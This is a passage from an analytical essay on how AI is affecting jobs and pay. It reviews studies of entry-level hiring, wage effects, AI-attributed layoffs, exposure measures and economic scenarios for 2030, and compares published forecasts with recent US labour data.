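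That comes to about 4,800 dollars each, or 6.7 per cent of a 72,000-dollar salary, so the figure seems to mean that pay ended up 6.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. If a 3 per cent yearly raise had shrunk by 6.7 per cent, the loss would be only about 140 dollars.

Edlich and Slok find that pay fell by 24.3 per cent for service workers and 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on the highest earners. There are reasons to doubt that AI caused falls this large. A fall of nearly a quarter within about two years would be extraordinary for any technology. Low-paid Americans also had unusually fast pay rises just after the pandemic, and a return to normal pay growth after 2023 would look much like an effect of AI in this comparison.

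The ADP records partly support Edlich and Slok. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay has grown somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs than in others, at all ages. The difference is small compared with the gap in young people's employment, and starting pay for young recruits has no clear link with exposure. But the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs where exposure is greatest, and ADP's sample has relatively few shop and restaurant workers.

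The Census paper's 13 per cent is the largest academic or official estimate here of a fall in pay, and it covers a different group, graduates starting their careers in subjects exposed to AI. It also combines lower pay for the same work with moves into worse-paid work. The distinction may not matter much to the graduates, but it matters for theories of wages. Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage predicts a fall in the price of a skill, whereas graduates could move to another industry without any such fall.

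Borri and colleagues found no decline in advertised pay. At more exposed companies it rose by about 1 per cent over three months and 0.6 per cent over six, though the six-month figure is not distinguishable from zero. A change in the mix of jobs could produce a rise of this size. For example, a firm that advertises 80 junior jobs at 50,000 dollars and 20 senior jobs at 100,000 offers an average of 60,000. If it drops four of the junior advertisements, the average rises by 0.7 per cent, though no job pays more than before.

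Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why AI would reduce hiring before it reduces pay. One is that employers are slow to change what they pay, so a firm that needs fewer juniors hires fewer of them at the usual salary. The other is that AI raises pay when it takes over simple tasks and lowers it when it takes over expert ones, as Autor and Thompson describe, and these two effects may roughly cancel. If the first explanation is right, steady pay today is weak evidence that pay will stay steady.

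### Unemployment, payrolls and layoffs

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Monthly figures vary, and in late September Berger (2026) reported growing evidence in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the labour market was regaining momentum. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and other economists describe the market as "low hire, low fire", since firms have been both recruiting and dismissing fewer people than usual. Low hiring makes a first job harder to find, even without any effect from AI.

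Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. That is more than all of the AI layoffs, but most of the construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished.

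Workers report far more job losses to AI than Goldman Sachs counted. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. In a workforce of 160 million, that would be 4.8 million people, or 23 times Goldman Sachs's count. With a sample this size, the true share could be as low as 2 per cent, which would still be more than three million people. About 9 per cent said they had won a promotion or other advancement because of AI.

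Neither number measures AI's effect on jobs. Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales or earlier over-hiring, because automation sounds better to investors. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* calls this "AI washing". Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Companies also have reasons not to mention AI. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while promoting AI heavily, but said it was reducing bureaucracy. Employees rarely see how their employer decided to cut jobs.

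Layoff counts also miss the main change in the ADP records, because a firm can leave a job unadvertised without dismissing anyone. There is some evidence of layoffs, though. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, follow unemployment insurance claims, which depend on people losing jobs and not on the reasons employers give. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this evidence suggests higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

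### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide who is exposed to AI. Edlich and Slok compared five measures and found that they agree about janitors, whose work is mostly physical, and differ most about occupations with higher scores. The studies described here use four main methods:

| Measure of exposure | Used by | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Whether anyone uses AI for those tasks, and what it costs |
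| Records of what people ask a chatbot to do | Brynjolfsson and colleagues; Edlich and Slok | Use of other companies' AI, and the purpose of a request |
| Surveys of people who use AI | Humlum and Vestergaard | Anything that has changed since the survey |
| Share prices | Borri and colleagues | Firms without listed shares, and investors' mistakes |

Edlich and Slok cite survey research by Bick and colleagues, which found that existing measures explain only about half of the differences in AI use between workers. Chat records also make AI use look more generic than it is. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract may appear as someone editing text.

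Borri and colleagues tried three occupational measures, including the ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, and found that none reliably predicted which companies would cut their job advertising. This does not necessarily contradict the ADP results, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations over three and a half years, whereas Borri and colleagues compare companies over a few months, starting in the summer of 2025. If firms had already cut back on hiring young programmers by then, their job advertising would already have been lower when the study began and would have changed little afterward.

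The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before agents began to account for most of OpenRouter's tokens in March 2026. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, also warns in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that some firms may change their hiring plans before they start using AI, in anticipation of it. A firm that expects agents to handle support calls next year might stop recruiting now, and a study that compares users of AI with non-users would wrongly count that firm as unaffected.

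Remote work could explain some of the apparent effect of AI on young workers, but researchers haven't settled the question. Jobs that people can do from home are also the ones AI can help with most, and juniors may learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere, which makes them less attractive to hire. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among young graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. In the ADP records, however, adjusting for remote work only reduces the gap for young workers from 18 to 15 per cent.

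My reading of this evidence would be wrong if it simply averaged the positive and null results, because they concern different people.

The losses appear among people starting out in office jobs exposed to AI. The studies that find no effect mostly look at the whole workforce or at people who already had jobs. The main exception is Fairlie and Wu's study of graduates, which includes many whose subjects have little to do with AI.

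### What early data can say about AI that matches people

Nearly all of these studies compare people or firms that are more exposed to AI with others that are less exposed. If AI reduced the demand for every kind of worker by 5 per cent, such a comparison would show no effect. The comparison can also exaggerate AI's effect. When a young person takes a warehouse job because no office is hiring, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, so one person's move widens the gap twice. If AI could do everything people can do, there would be no unexposed group to compare with, and researchers would have to rely on national totals, which also reflect interest rates, trade and immigration.

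Strong overall figures for jobs and pay would not rule out a later collapse in wages, because wages rise before they collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Losses among a few groups would not be clear evidence of a coming collapse either, since earlier waves of automation also caused them.

So far, employers seem to have recruited fewer juniors before dismissing staff or changing pay, so entry-level hiring in exposed occupations is a better early warning than the unemployment rate or the number of layoffs. Another useful sign is the age up to which employment falls. In the ADP records, experience protects workers in occupations that employ many graduates, but in occupations with few graduates the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs already extends to workers of about 30. If the gap spread to people in their forties, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that AI replaces only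 textbook knowledge.

None of the studies covers an occupation that agents can do from start to finish, because there isn't one yet. They measure what happens when AI takes over some of a job's tasks and people keep the rest. In Restrepo's model, pay drops suddenly when a group of workers loses its last task, and no one has been able to observe that yet.

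## How fast change could come and who would lose first

When demand for some kind of work falls, the speed of the fall largely determines whether the people who do it accept lower pay, move to other work or end up unemployed. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that in normal times 0.63 per cent of American office workers leave a job each month and start looking for another, which is about 7 per cent a year. If AI reduces the need for office staff by 3 per cent a year, firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave, but at 15 per cent a year they have to dismiss staff. Slow change also does harm, mostly to people looking for a job, including new graduates.

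Lower pay could in principle keep everyone employed, but pay adjusts slowly. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that employers usually reset base pay once a year and seldom cut it in money terms, so if real pay has to fall a long way, inflation may take a decade to lower it. Workers who lose their jobs and find new ones typically earn 10 to 20 per cent less, and those who change occupation lose the most. Few people change occupation, and only 10 per cent of unemployed American managers and professionals who find work take a manual or personal-service job, compared with 28 per cent of sales and office staff.

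### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built these delays into a model of the American economy. The team includes Jones, the economist behind the weak-link argument, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. Korinek, who co-wrote *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, is on leave at Anthropic. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, but the views are the team's own.

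They divide workers into two groups. The 62 per cent in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are exposed to AI, and everyone else is not. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear. The figures for output, pay and employment follow month by month. These are the results for the start of 2030:

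| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment of cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
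| Unemployment of all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 per cent, mostly in the two years after 2027. Jobs are lost faster than workers leave voluntarily, so firms make mass layoffs. Total wages end up only 0.5 per cent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 per cent higher. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would compensate cognitive workers for their losses.

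Other workers gain because there is more demand for building and care work in a richer economy, and few laid-off office workers can move into those jobs. If people could change occupation instantly and without difficulty, the paper's formulas would give everyone the same wage, about 7 per cent higher than without AI. The 11.5 per cent loss and the 33.6 per cent gain therefore both come from the difficulty of changing occupation.

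How fast pay adjusts decides what form the loss takes. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive pay closes half of the gap to the level that would employ everyone each year. They also tried other speeds in the extreme scenario:

| Share of the gap that closes each year | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment of cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| All, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half | −11.5% | 17.9% |
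| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% |

If pay adjusts at once, almost nobody is out of work, but cognitive workers lose two fifths of their pay. If pay hardly adjusts, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs do slightly better than they would without AI. Economists disagree about how fast an adjustment to assume. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly fast one because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, when the shocks were large and visible.

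Korinek and colleagues do not offer the scenarios as predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They leave out progress in robotics, which would threaten the gains of electricians and carers, and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which could lead to further job losses. They also assume, optimistically, that a laid-off analyst who becomes an electrician immediately earns an experienced electrician's pay. The result for average pay depends heavily on investment. In the extreme scenario, average pay is 30 per cent higher than without AI if investors supply all the machines firms want without requiring a higher return, and 9 per cent lower if investors respond weakly.

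Workers could also do badly with less capable AI. Korinek and colleagues combined the capabilities of the substantial scenario with slow investment, no new tasks and AI that nearly always replaces people. In that case, GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain.

### When AI systems apply for jobs

The search for work matters even more in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), which simulates a labor market where AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, and wages never change. Each firm hires the cheapest applicant who is good enough, adds positions when it expects them to be profitable, and dismisses a person if an AI worker would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs.

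| Cost of an AI worker, relative to a person's wage | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Positions at all firms (250 without AI) | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 312 | 22 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 297 | 22 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 290 | 0 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 277 | 0 |

Unemployment rises most when AI costs as much as a person. Cheap AI makes it profitable for firms to expand, and people get some of the new positions. Expensive AI gives firms less reason to grow, but AI workers still fill many vacancies. They apply to five firms every period, while a person gets about one chance. Firms choose the person when both cost the same, but often no person has applied. Limiting AI workers to one application per period barely helps, because they apply every period and never hold out for better pay.

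When firms expand, the effect on unemployment depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If AI costs 70 per cent of the wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when customers respond weakly and by 0.3 points when they respond strongly. If firms cannot add positions at all, it rises by 23.7 points. Most dismissed people find other work. Making dismissal too expensive to be worthwhile prevents only about 60 per cent of the job losses, because firms still fill vacancies with AI.

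Fofanah writes that the results show a mechanism and "put no numbers on real markets". About 28 per cent of the simulated people are out of work even before AI arrives, far above the rate in any normal economy. Because wages in the model are fixed, displacement can only show up as unemployment, whereas in Korinek and colleagues' model flexible pay absorbs nearly all of it. The finding about equal costs is the least convincing, because a real firm has little reason to set up and supervise an AI worker that saves it nothing. The idea that people can lose out on vacancies without any rise in dismissals is more believable and fits the American payroll records.

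### Three kinds of worker

Jackson and Kanik, economists at Stanford and Glasgow, ask whose pay falls when AI improves. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, sort workers by their role in production instead of their level of skill:

- Substitutable workers, such as customer-service agents and routine coders, do work that AI can do.
- Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and can also work in other industries.
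- Workers specific to final goods, such as doctors, teachers and managers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

A substitutable worker's pay falls with the price of AI, like Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage. The pay of complementary workers grows faster than GDP, because AI companies compete for them with everyone else. Workers specific to final goods receive a constant share of output, so their pay grows in line with GDP. While AI is replacing the first group,

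complementary pay ÷ substitutable pay = (A × Φ)^(1/α),

where A is the productivity of AI production, α is the share of complementary labour in making AI and Φ is a constant that depends on α.

The paper's charts use groups of equal size and importance, and one version has α at one half. With those values and starting pay set to 100, the formulas give:

| AI productivity, compared with when firms first use it | Substitutable | Complementary | Specific to final goods |
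|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.4 times | 70 | 137 | 104 |
| 1.7 times | 55 | 165 | 110 |
| 5 times | 78 | 235 | 157 |
| 10.4 times | 100 | 300 | 200 |

Once AI is 1.7 times as productive as at the start, the last substitutable workers have left ordinary production for AI companies, where they do jobs such as checking AI's output. Their pay then rises with GDP, but AI has to become another six times as productive before their pay returns to its starting level. That would take about 25 years from the start if AI's productivity improved by 10 per cent a year, and less than three and a half if it doubled every year. Fast progress therefore shortens the period of low pay in this model, although it makes unemployment worse when people need time to change jobs. If AI companies have no use for these workers, their pay never stops falling.

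Retraining helps the workers who move to the better-paid group, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the first two groups, because the formula doesn't depend on how many people are in each. A monopoly in AI would charge more and slow adoption, so substitutable workers would lose less, but the economy would also produce less.

The model has no unemployment because it assumes that workers find new jobs immediately. It also assumes that AI cannot replace managers and doctors, but digital workers that matched human abilities could replace them. Available data suggest that AI has not become a substitute for skilled workers in general. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and highly skilled labour combined with equipment, which makes them weak complements.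 But its data on the stock of AI equipment end in 2024, before agents were widely used, and it finds that AI is still a very small input.

### What forecasters expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known warning in May 2025, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. His emphasis has since shifted, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (2026). In May 2026 Amodei suggested that people could do much more of whatever work AI left to them, but in June he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. In July, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

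Economists as a group expect much less disruption than Amodei. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 of 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, their median forecasts for 2030 were 3.3 per cent annual economic growth and 6 per cent unemployment, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports on his blog. They expected more people to leave the workforce, and the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 per cent to 59.1 per cent by 2030 and 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing about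 half of the fall.

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which assumes no progress in robots, produces growth of 15 per cent and unemployment of 12 per cent. The two forecasts differ mainly on how quickly firms would put such AI to use. The economists expected slow adoption and shortages of power and chips, which are good reasons to expect a delay. But it is hard to see why growth would reach only 3.3 per cent once robots outperformed people at nearly every industrial task.

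The public expects something in between. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median outcome for 2030 was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 per cent.

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a joint statement on AI and the economy (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed it (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

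The statement calls for preparation but gives no probabilities or job figures, so it is not a forecast. The list of signatories is more informative because it includes Acemoglu, who has long doubted large claims about AI and productivity. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he is now more worried about near-term disruption. A month before the statement, *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the total number of jobs. Half expected no net effect, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

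### Which forecasts have held up

Most of these forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that could work as a mid-level engineer that year. That was too early, because engineers were still directing Claude in September 2026, even though it wrote most of Anthropic's code.

Axios reported in May 2025 that many expected businesses to switch to agents gradually and then suddenly, perhaps in 2026. No sudden change has appeared in national employment figures. McCrory's forecast, which runs until July 2027, looks sound so far because unemployment fell from 4.2 per cent in June 2026 to 4.0 per cent in November.

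Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030. The earliest date in his range has passed without unemployment coming close to 10 per cent, and about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed to reach that level. His warning about entry-level jobs has more support, since young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. That is still well short of the half he warned about. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so today's low unemployment doesn't rule out even the extreme one.
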